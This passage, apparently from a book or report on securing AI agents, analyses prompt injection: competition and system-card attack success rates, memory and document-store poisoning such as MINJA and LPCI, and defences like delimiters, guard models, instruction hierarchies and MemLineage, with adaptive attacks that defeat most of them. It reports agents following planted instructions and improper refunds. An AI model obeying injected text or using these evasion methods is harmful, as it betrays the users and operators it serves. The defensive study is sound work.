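Competitions bring in people who invent new attacks and change them when they fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their policies. They succeeded more than 62,000 times across 22 leading models. The average attack success rates, in per cent, were:

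| Type of violation | Indirect injection | Direct injection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a forbidden action | 36.8 | 4.2 | 15.9 |
| Revealing confidential data | 29.8 | 7.8 | 17.1 |
| Producing forbidden content | 15.9 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| Pursuing conflicting objectives | – | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| All types | 27.1 | 5.7 | 12.7 |

An improper refund would be a forbidden action, and in that row indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones. Part of the gap may come from differences between the scenarios, since the competition was not a controlled test of the same attack by both routes. The gap is still large enough that an operator should not treat a model's resistance to hostile users as evidence that it will resist hostile documents.

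Dividing the competition's 62,000 successes by its 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, well below the 12.7% average in the table, so the average must count or weight the attempts differently.

The organisers then measured how the success rate of a selected set of attacks rose with repeated tries. For most models, it approached 100% within ten queries per forbidden behaviour. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Because the attacks were selected, these results apply to an attacker who already has a good collection, and someone starting from nothing would probably do worse.

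A later competition concentrated on indirect injection. A team from Gray Swan, which tests AI systems by attacking them, and other organisations including Meta reported the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios where agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants tried to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, in 3.2% of attempts.

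Some attacks succeeded against every model in the competition. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. If the refund agent received two hostile emails a day and they succeeded at those rates, the shop would lose money about once every 100 days with Claude Opus 4.5 and about once every six days with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The Gray Swan team also identified attack strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on models from several developers, which they take as a sign of fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But when the organisers released 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, a family of Chinese models, none of them worked on any closed-source model in the competition. An attacker who practises on a freely downloadable model may therefore learn something useful about a closed one, but the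 attacks themselves may not transfer.

The rate for indirect attacks fell from 27.1% in 2025 to 3.2% in 2026. The models probably improved, but the two competitions cannot show how much of the fall came from that. Participants in 2026 also had to hide the attack from the user, the scenarios were different, and the 3.2% is a simple share of attempts, while the 27.1% is an average calculated some other way.

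### Success rates for recent models

Developers now publish prompt injection results in their models' system cards. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

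*When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) explains that these figures are for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. In a coding test, the same model had an attack success rate of 0%. A company that read only the coding result would have been far too confident in choosing the model for screen-based work.

The rise from 17.8% to 78.6% also shows that repeated attempts are not independent. If they were, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. Most likely, attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail all 200 times in others. If so, the average is less useful to an operator than knowing which kind of scenario their own agent resembles.

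OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Two related models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the indirect attacks. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks.

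OpenAI worked with Gray Swan on an outside test, which used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
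| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's selected attacks | 15 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |

Readers can compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra within one test, with some caution about safeguards, but comparisons across tests are much less reliable. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both have a rate of 8.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, from the 2026 competition, is the share of single attempts that succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra's is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. GPT-6 Astra's average rate per attempt could be as low as 0.6%, if each successful series contained only one success,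 or as high as 8.5%, if every attempt in those series succeeded.

The two OpenAI tests also give different estimates of how much the newer model improved. Its failure rate fell eighteenfold against GPT-Red but only about threefold against Gray Swan's attacks. If attempts were independent, the different number of attempts in each test would explain little of this gap. At the GPT-Red rates, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 44% of the time against Sol and 3% against Astra, which is still a fourteenfold difference.

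A better explanation may be that OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-6 Astra as well as to test it. A model trained against one attacker may resist that attacker better than it resists people who try other methods. Gray Swan's result is therefore a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks. However, Gray Swan's selected attacks date from before GPT-6 Astra's release, so nobody had designed them for that model. People who could study the model and adapt to it might succeed more often.

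OpenAI also tested how its models respond to instructions they come across by chance. It gave an agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent could reach only a simulated message board, where planted messages urged it to do things such as disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use. Astra's result comes from only one planted board, so it does not show that Astra would ignore every such message elsewhere.

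In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmarks. The statement did not include how often attacks succeeded, so the result cannot be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%.

The rates above do not apply to the companies' newer models. Anthropic announced its latest pair in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Google's current model is Gemini 4, several versions after the Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competitions.

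The word "safeguards" is also ambiguous. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic gives Fable strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards protect the public from a harmful user, but the refund agent needs safeguards that protect an honest user from a harmful document, and a model can have one kind without the other.

Syed and colleagues see the same difficulty across research on agents, where studies differ in their tasks, their assumptions about the attacker and how they report results. The most useful test for the shop would use its own tools and the kinds of email and order record its agent reads, and would allow as many attempts as a real fraudster could make.

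### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these rates is the probability of a real breach, a point TechRepublic makes about OpenAI's figures. Estimating that probability would require knowing how often attackers try, how often an agent reads their text and how often the application then acts on it.

The public record contains many attempts and demonstrations but much less confirmed harm. The only known damage from the 2022 Twitter bot hijacking was embarrassment, and the malicious code in Amazon Q's 2025 update never reached the agent.

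For 2026, Microsoft's statement about attacks on company agents supports the claim that attacks took place but not any estimate of the damage.

Companies that sell detection products count the suspicious texts their products find, which may include researchers' tests, jokes and false alarms. A blocked text is at most an attempt, and the count cannot show whether the agent would have followed it. These counts cannot confirm harm, which requires the text itself, a record that the agent read it, the tool call that followed and evidence of the resulting loss.

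Few operators are likely to have all four, and some attacks leave little evidence. An unexpected refund may prompt someone to investigate, but a slanted summary leaves no unusual tool call to find. If the refund agent pays 80 euros for one lamp, the shop will probably record the loss as a clerical error or ordinary customer fraud, and it won't be counted among attacks on AI agents.

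## Injected instructions that stay in memory and document stores

A hostile email usually stops affecting the refund agent once the agent has dealt with it, because the next request starts with a fresh context window. But many agents save notes, summaries or records of finished tasks and search them when a new request comes in. If the refund agent reads a false claim about where a customer wants refunds sent and saves it as a note, it may find that note a month later among its own records, with no sign that the claim came from a stranger.

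Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two operations. Let $M_t$ be the memory after session $t$, $x_t$ the user's request and $\tau_t$ the full record of the session, including tool results. Before the session, a search $\rho$ picks out the saved material $c_t$ that goes into the context window. After it, a writing step $U$ updates the memory:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

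Hostile text enters the memory as part of $\tau_t$ and comes back in a later $c_t$.

Unlike someone who tampers with the registry, the attacker needs no write access, because the agent saves the injected instructions itself. The attacker has less control over the result, though, since a saved instruction has an effect only if the search retrieves it and the model follows it. A signature on the registry prompt doesn't cover the memory, which is supposed to change after every session.

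### Document stores

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes the same problem in retrieval databases, which applications search for passages to add to a prompt. In its example, people enter their favourite books in a web form, and an attacker enters an instruction instead of a title. When a user asks what another person likes to read, the application retrieves the instruction along with that person's genuine entry and names the book the attacker chose.

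The attacker used the form only as the operator intended. Text from a wiki or code repository can enter a store the same way if the operator copies material from those sources into it. NVIDIA's example is an illustration, with no success rate. NVIDIA advises restricting who can add material and in what form, which is easy for book titles but much harder for customers' emails.

### MINJA and shared memory

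Earlier research on poisoned agent memory often assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only sends queries, like any other user.

The tested agents save past queries with the reasoning that followed, and use the most similar records as worked examples for new queries. An attacker's queries lead the agent to save records in which it treats one patient's data as another's. When a genuine user later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records and repeats the faulty reasoning, which could give the user the wrong prescription.

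MINJA depends on all users sharing one memory. If the shop kept a separate memory for each customer, an attacker would first have to get into the victim's account.

On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim produced the reasoning the attacker wanted. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients in one hospital database to 98.9% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

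The set-up favoured the attacker because the memories started with four records or none. For the medical and shopping agents, the researchers then mixed 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary ones, none of which concerned the victim, so the search had no genuine records about the same patient or product to retrieve instead of the malicious ones. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapping patients but stayed above 80% in the two other settings tested. A large memory may therefore protect some agents and not others, depending on which records the search ranks first.

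Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, report a later attack that needs only one interaction, again without access to the memory store.

### From storage to action

MemoryDojo separately measures whether an agent stores a hostile passage, retrieves it and acts on it. Yang and colleagues gave 93 series of tasks, each in a single area such as banking or travel, to an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. They added one hostile passage to a tool result in the first task and did not intervene again. They repeated the test with five memory systems, and then with passages that another model had tuned to each system. The figures are percentages.

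| Memory system | Runs that stored the passage | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | The same, with a tuned passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Four of the systems stored the passage almost every time, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. Graphiti keeps detailed records of each session, but its search returns short facts that can leave the hostile part out. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts before saving, which may be why it stored the passage less often.

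With A-MEM, the agent acted on the passage in 23.4% of the later tasks in which it was retrieved, and $0.898 \times 0.234$ gives the 21.0% in the table. In the first task, where the agent read the passage directly, it acted on it 25.3% of the time. Each later task was therefore slightly safer, but a series had 8.6 tasks on average, so a run with A-MEM led to about 1.6 improper actions in later tasks, compared with 0.25 in the first.

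A fuller memory reduced the effect here too. In task series that mixed several areas of work, Yang and colleagues first loaded about 48 ordinary conversations into each memory. The share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% (Letta) and 5.3% (Memora). With Memora, the agent still did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of runs.

Hostile content can also spread, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may save a record of what it did, and later sessions can retrieve that record as a precedent. With tuned passages, in 13% of the A-MEM tasks where the agent retrieved hostile content, it retrieved only these later copies, which would have remained even if the original entry had been deleted.

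Coding agents that keep their memory in files appear harder to trick into saving injected instructions. *Bad Memory* reports that Claude Code and Codex did not readily overwrite their own instruction files when outside content told them to, although the researchers tested this only in an initial exploration. When memory software saves every session automatically, the model does not decide what is stored.

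A model that resisted hostile text in a file did not necessarily remove it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in every trial to add code that would expose a private login key, but it left the instruction to add it in the file each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the same instruction in eight of ten single-session trials, so a user who switched to the cheaper model could be exposed to an attack that the stronger one had refused to carry out.

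The studies also define success differently. For MINJA, an attack succeeds if a later answer contains the intended reasoning. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), an attack succeeds as soon as the agent writes the instruction to memory, and the paper measures the instruction's influence on later sessions separately. By this second definition, four of the systems in the table would score about 98%.

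### Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection

Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, describe hostile instructions, often encoded, that sit in an agent's memory, documents or tool outputs until some condition activates them. They call this a novel class of vulnerability and report an overall success rate of 43% in about 1,700 tests on five platforms.

| Platform | Tests | Blocked | Ambiguous | Executed |
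|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 2 | 26 | 68 (70.8%) |
| Llama 3 | 400 | 2 | 202 | 196 (49.0%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 400 | 16 | 189 | 195 (48.8%) |
| Claude | 400 | 83 | 191 | 126 (31.5%) |
| ChatGPT | 405 | 344 | 0 | 61 (15.1%) |
| All | 1,701 | 447 | 608 | 646 (38.0%) |

The 43% is the unweighted average of the five platforms' rates, so Gemini's 96 tests count as much as ChatGPT's 405. Pooling all the tests gives 38%.

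The ambiguous results matter more than the choice of average. They make up 36% of the tests, and counting them all as successes would raise the pooled rate to 74%. Atta and colleagues count them as passes for Gemini, Claude and Llama 3, but not for Mixtral.

The paper also leaves unclear what happened in a successful test. It defines an executed test as one where the platform processed the prompt and ran its logic. It has a separate category for executed prompts that led to observable, security-relevant actions, but the two counts are identical on every platform. Either every executed prompt led to such an action, or the team did not measure the two separately. The distinction matters because a model that only wrote that it had approved an invoice would be a much weaker result than an agent that called a payment tool.

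The tests included encoded instructions, delayed activation, altered user roles, poisoned documents and poisoned tools. Atta and colleagues do not report the number of tests or the results for each kind, so the 43% does not show how often an instruction survived in memory and took effect in a later session. They also do not describe the memory they attached to Llama 3 and Mixtral, which have no memory of their own.

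The evidence for their proposed defence is weaker still. The paper reports that the defence blocked 84.94% of attacks when the team applied it to the tests afterwards, which is exactly the rate at which ChatGPT blocked them without it. *LPCI* (2025), a September version of the paper, instead reports that the defence cut the attack success rate from 43% to 5.3%.

The claim that LPCI is new is hard to accept in full. Atta and colleagues cite Johann Rehberger's 2024 demonstration of spyware instructions planted in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The September version acknowledges MINJA but says that MINJA did not explore encoded, delayed or conditional instructions. That distinction is fair, but AgentPoison, a 2024 method that Dong, Xu and colleagues discuss, had already planted memory records that took effect only when a chosen trigger appeared, though its attacker needed direct access to the memory.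 LPCI is better understood as a name for a combination of known methods. The name may still be useful to testers, because a check that covers only one session would miss all of these attacks.

### MemLineage

Suppose the refund agent reads a hostile email, saves a summary of it and later uses that summary to write a monthly report on refund practice. If the agent signs everything it saves, the report's signature will show that the agent wrote it, but not that part of it came from a stranger's email.

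Screening memories for suspicious wording can miss a false statement written in ordinary language, such as a customer's claim to have returned two lamps. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), content screening rejected none of 360 poisoned memories.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, therefore propose recording where each entry came from as well as who wrote it. Their system, MemLineage, gives every entry a signature, a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a list of parents, meaning the material in the context window when the agent wrote the entry. Each parent $p$ of an entry $c$ has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the entry. If $P_c$ is the set of parents and $\tau$ now stands for a threshold that the operator chooses, then

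$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p).$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. An entry therefore takes the worst trust level among the parents whose influence on it exceeds the threshold. The summary of the hostile email would be level 3, and so would the monthly report. The agent could still use both to answer ordinary questions, but MemLineage would block a sensitive action, such as a payment, based on them.

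Almost every refund at the shop starts with an email from outside, so a blanket refusal would not suit it. MemLineage also lets the operator decide which sources may supply each value in a tool call. The shop could accept the order number from the email but require the amount to come from the order database. If a trusted value is available, the system can use it in place of the attacker's. In 13 cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a blanket block prevented all the legitimate actions, while rules for individual values allowed nine of them and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

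Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage on three scripted attacks. All three worked without a defence, two worked when the memory had only signatures, and none worked against MemLineage. Because the scripts always play out the same way, these tests show that the rules work as designed, but not how often they would fail in use.

Tests with live models were small. In one, the agent summarised an untrusted document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With the MemLineage defence, neither model did, but with so few trials, the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28%. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, with or without the defence.

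Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking cases from AgentDojo with an agent they had set up to trust tool results. The attack succeeded in all six cases without MemLineage and in none with it. The agent completed the user's task in two cases when the system only refused the bad call, and in four when the system substituted trusted values. AgentDojo has no memory between sessions, and the researchers took the trusted values from the benchmark's answers, so the result supports the check on actions but not the tracking of lineage through memory.

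Saving an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries takes about 0.7 milliseconds, far less than a call to a language model. These times apply to the simplest weighting, which gives every parent a weight of 1. Asking a second model to judge each parent's influence would mark fewer harmless entries as untrusted but would add a model call for every entry saved. Ouyang and Hou tested this option only with scripted scores.

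MemLineage assumes that attackers cannot alter the program that runs the agent, steal its signing keys or tamper with the model. It also needs a record of every parent of an entry. If no recorded parent has a weight above the threshold, the system treats the entry as trusted, so a missing parent record can make hostile material look safe.

Long chains of summaries can also cause entries to lose their untrusted label. In one of the scripted tests, the weight at step $k$ was $0.9 \times 0.7^{k-1}$, so the fifth summary had a weight of about 0.22 and lost its label under a threshold of 0.3. A lower threshold keeps the label for longer but marks more harmless entries as untrusted. The operator can also refuse sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parents. This protects against missing links, but it also blocks legitimate instructions that a user has asked the agent to remember.

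MemLineage treats users' prompts as trusted by default, but in MINJA the attacker is a user. A shop whose agent uses one memory for all customers would have to label customers' messages as external and reserve the trusted level for staff. Even then, MemLineage restricts only actions the operator has listed as sensitive, so a poisoned note could still lead the agent to misinform a customer about refund rights.

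## Cleaning and screening text before the model acts on it

MemLineage lets hostile text into the agent's memory and restricts what the agent can do with it. Operators also try to intervene earlier by removing or rewriting suspicious passages, marking outside text as data, having another model look for injections, or training the agent's own model to give outside text less authority. Each of these defenses can lower the success rate of known attacks, but researchers have bypassed all of them with attacks designed to do so.

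### Removing or rewriting suspicious text

Sanitisation comes from older software, where it can be completely effective. Suppose the shop's website puts a customer's surname into a database query. In SQL, the database language, a quotation mark ends a piece of text, so a hostile customer could type one and continue with a command. The program can prevent this by escaping the mark, which means adding a character that makes the database treat the mark as part of the name. Escaping works because SQL has a formal grammar, so a programmer can list every character that could end the text. Parameterised queries make this list unnecessary.

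Nobody can write a complete list of dangerous phrases in ordinary language, because almost any sentence can work as an instruction in some context, including a plain statement of a shop's supposed policy. If the shop deletes one well-known attack phrase from its emails, an attacker can make the same request in other words or another language.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against this kind of blocking for the same reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. The fixes for SQL injection enforce a separation between data and instructions that language models don't have, so David C, like Willison, thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

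The article recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone with less authority can trick into using its greater authority. Operators should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. David C also fears that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 after developers had spent years building websites vulnerable to it, as companies add language models to most of their applications.

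Sanitisation works for values with a fixed form. If the application takes only an eight-digit order number from an email, no instruction can come with it. But a refund agent also has to read the customer's explanation, which has no fixed form. A filter that deletes anything resembling an instruction might remove an honest customer's request to send the money to a new card.

A gentler option is to have a model paraphrase the outside text before the agent reads it, which disrupts attacks that rely on an exact string of characters. However, a faithful paraphrase preserves the meaning of a malicious request, such as one for an improper refund. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested paraphrasing with two small models, using strings that a program had optimised to make the agent obey. Strings optimised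 against an undefended agent succeeded in 53% of cases with Vicuna-7B and 8% with Llama3-8B. Strings optimised to survive paraphrasing succeeded in 79% and 54%, respectively.

### Marking text that comes from outside

The application can leave outside text, such as an email, intact but put delimiters around it to mark where it begins and ends, and tell the model not to follow instructions between them. One version of spotlighting, a family of methods from Microsoft researchers, encodes the outside text, for example as a string of letters and digits, so that all of it looks different from the operator's instructions. The model then has to decode the text to use it, which weaker models may do badly. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's task after the outside text.

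An attacker who knows the delimiters can imitate the closing one, so that the rest of the email appears to come from the operator. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, therefore pick a pair of delimiters at random for each request. Suppose the list has $n$ pairs and the attacker knows the list but has to guess which pair is in use. If a correct guess always succeeds and a wrong one succeeds with average probability $\bar{P}$, the attacker's overall chance is

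$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{P}.$$

With 100 pairs and $\bar{P}$ at 5%, this comes to 5.95%. A longer list reduces only the first term. The second term covers hostile text that influences the model without imitating a delimiter, and an attacker can increase this term by writing more persuasive text.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 fixed attacks against an agent that summarised text. The attack success rate was 1.83% with GPT-3.5, 1.92% with GPT-4, 4.28% with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% with Llama 3.3. They say the method blocks over 98% of attacks across models, but their figures support this only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

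Results for simpler marking vary widely. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that delimiters reduced the attack success rate only from 54.5% to 51.5%, while repeating the user's task reduced it to 29.9%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used fixed attacks from the same benchmark, AgentDojo, and reported rates as low as 1% for spotlighting and sandwiching. Differences in the models and in how successes were counted probably explain much of the gap. For example, *PromptArmor* counted an attacker's goal as reached if any of four attacks worked. An operator cannot assume that a published rate for delimiters will hold for another agent.

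### Detecting injections with another model

A detector can be a small classifier trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, or a general language model that receives a request to look for injections. PromptArmor takes the second approach. In the refund agent, it would work as follows:

1. The agent looks up an order, and the application receives the record, including the customer's delivery note.
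2. Before the agent's model reads the record, the application sends it to a guard model and asks whether it contains an injected instruction.
3. If the guard finds none, the application passes the record on unchanged.
4. If the guard finds one, it copies out the passage. The application searches the record for that passage, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it.
5. The agent continues with the rest of the record.

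Deleting only the suspicious passage lets the agent finish its task, but some detectors discard the whole tool result. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, PromptGuard, with the small model Qwen3-4B. Under five fixed attacks, the agent completed the user's task in 26% of cases with PromptGuard and 44% without it. PromptGuard's effectiveness also varied widely by type of attack. It cut the success rate of one attack from 25% to zero, but that of another only from 42% to 31%.

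Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo's 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The agent itself always ran on GPT-4.1.

| Detector | Contaminated results missed | False alarms on clean results | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 15.74% | 11.24% | 6.84% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.23% | 0.07% | 0.47% |
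| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.13% | 0.56% | 0.00% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.47% | 0.34% | 0.08% |
| Small classifier from Protect AI | 22.03% | 28.41% | 18.92% |

GPT-4.1 followed injected instructions in more than half of the cases as an agent, but it missed almost no injections as a guard. Detecting an injection is apparently easier for a model than ignoring one during another task. A guard does need to be a capable model. The smallest one tested, Qwen3-0.6B, raised false alarms on 63% of clean results, and when it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of contaminated ones. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 made almost no errors.

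An attacker can also write text aimed at the guard model, as in Marco Buono's early example. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against this with a program that generated attacks and kept the ones that worked best on the defended agent. These attacks succeeded in 0.34% of cases, but in only 37% with no defence in place, compared with 70% for attacks the program had developed against an undefended agent. The search had therefore found rather weak attacks, so the 0.34% is poor evidence of how well PromptArmor would resist a skilled attacker.

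Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) later used a stronger attacker in *PISmith*, a language model that learned by trial and error to write injections. They tested PromptArmor and six other defences for Qwen3-4B on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions about documents. Every defence either let many attacks through or made the model much less useful when nobody was attacking it. The tasks in this comparison did not involve tools, so the result does not measure how well PromptArmor protects an agent.

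### Missed attacks and false alarms

The earlier calculation for repeated refund attempts applies to filters too. If a filter stops 95% of independent attempts, the probability that at least one of 20 gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A filter that stops 99% of hostile emails would lower the chance that at least one of 20 gets through to 18%, but sending 100 emails would raise it back to 63%. An email that gets past the filter does not guarantee a refund, though. If the model follows one in ten of the hostile emails that reach it and the application pays each time, the attacker's chance of a refund from 20 emails is about 10% with the earlier, weaker filter.

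Independence is a strong assumption. Twenty copies of one email would probably all pass or all fail, so repeating the same text gains the attacker little. An attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than the formula predicts. Independence also matters when adding a second filter. Two independent filters that each miss 5% would together miss only 0.25%, but two filters trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same emails.

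False alarms matter too, because most emails are honest. Suppose one email in 1,000 is malicious, and the filter detects 95% of malicious emails and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087.$$

Out of 100,000 emails, 100 of which are malicious, the filter catches 95 malicious emails and wrongly flags 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of its alarms are correct, so staff who review every alarm might soon stop checking carefully. If the application deletes flagged passages automatically, staff don't have to review alarms, but about 1,000 honest customers may have part of their message ignored.

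The false alarm rate therefore matters more here than the detection rate. At PromptArmor's measured rates and the same share of malicious emails, 15% of alarms would be correct if GPT-4.1 were the guard and 59% if GPT-4o were, although GPT-4.1 misses slightly fewer attacks. With the small Protect AI classifier, about one alarm in 370 would be correct. These figures assume that the shop's emails are as easy to classify as AgentDojo's tool results. Customers who write to a refund department often give instructions, so the real false alarm rate could be higher.

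### Training the model to rank instructions by source

Developers can also rank the agent's sources of text and train its model on examples in which sources conflict, so that it follows the higher-ranked one. The operator's system prompt usually ranks highest, followed by the user, then tool results and documents. OpenAI researchers described this approach in 2024 as an instruction hierarchy. StruQ, a method from the same year, trains the model on correct responses to contaminated input. SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, use pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that follows the user.

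Meta-SecAlign training adds no guard model and discards no data, but it can make the model worse at ordinary work. In tests by He and colleagues, an agent on Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before the training and 30% after. The training cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.5% to 0.8%.

OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B on an instruction hierarchy, but fixed attacks still succeeded against it in 47% of the cases He and colleagues tested. The training presumably lowered the rate, but the study had no version of the model without it for comparison.

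An attacker can try to bypass the ranking by making an email look like a message from a higher-ranked source. Nasr and colleagues report that most of their attempts against models with this kind of training used this method.

### Results under adaptive attack

Zhan and colleagues published the first of two broad tests in March 2025. They tested eight defences, including detectors, delimiters, sandwiching, paraphrasing and extra training, on 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. Without a defence, the original attacks succeeded in 56% of cases with Vicuna-7B and 9% with Llama3-8B. The defences mostly lowered these rates; extra training, for example, reduced Vicuna-7B's to 12%. The team then optimised the hostile text against each defence separately, and every success rate rose above 50%, even for Llama3-8B, where the original attacks had succeeded far less often without any defence.

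A trained detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but 1% of the new ones aimed at Vicuna-7B and 10% of those aimed at Llama3-8B. Another filter looked for text to which a language model assigns low probability, a sign of machine-made gibberish. It flagged 65% of attacks that contained such gibberish, but only 1% of attacks made with a method that produced more natural sentences.

The attackers in this test had full access to the models, the defences and the prompts, which few real attackers would have. The models were small and already old, and the team tested each defence alone. The study shows that these eight defences can fail, but not how often they would fail in a current product.

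In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team used programs that repeatedly wrote, scored and revised attacks, and held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

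| Defence against injection | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

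The tenth defense, DataSentinel, gives a second model a secret word to repeat and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The team bypassed it in every case. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with the team's, as steep a rise as for spotlighting and sandwiching.

Many of the texts that got past the detectors contained nothing openly hostile. Some looked like ordinary notes about company procedure, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many legitimate notes. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

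The rates in the table do not rank the defences, since Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences.

### The cost to real attackers

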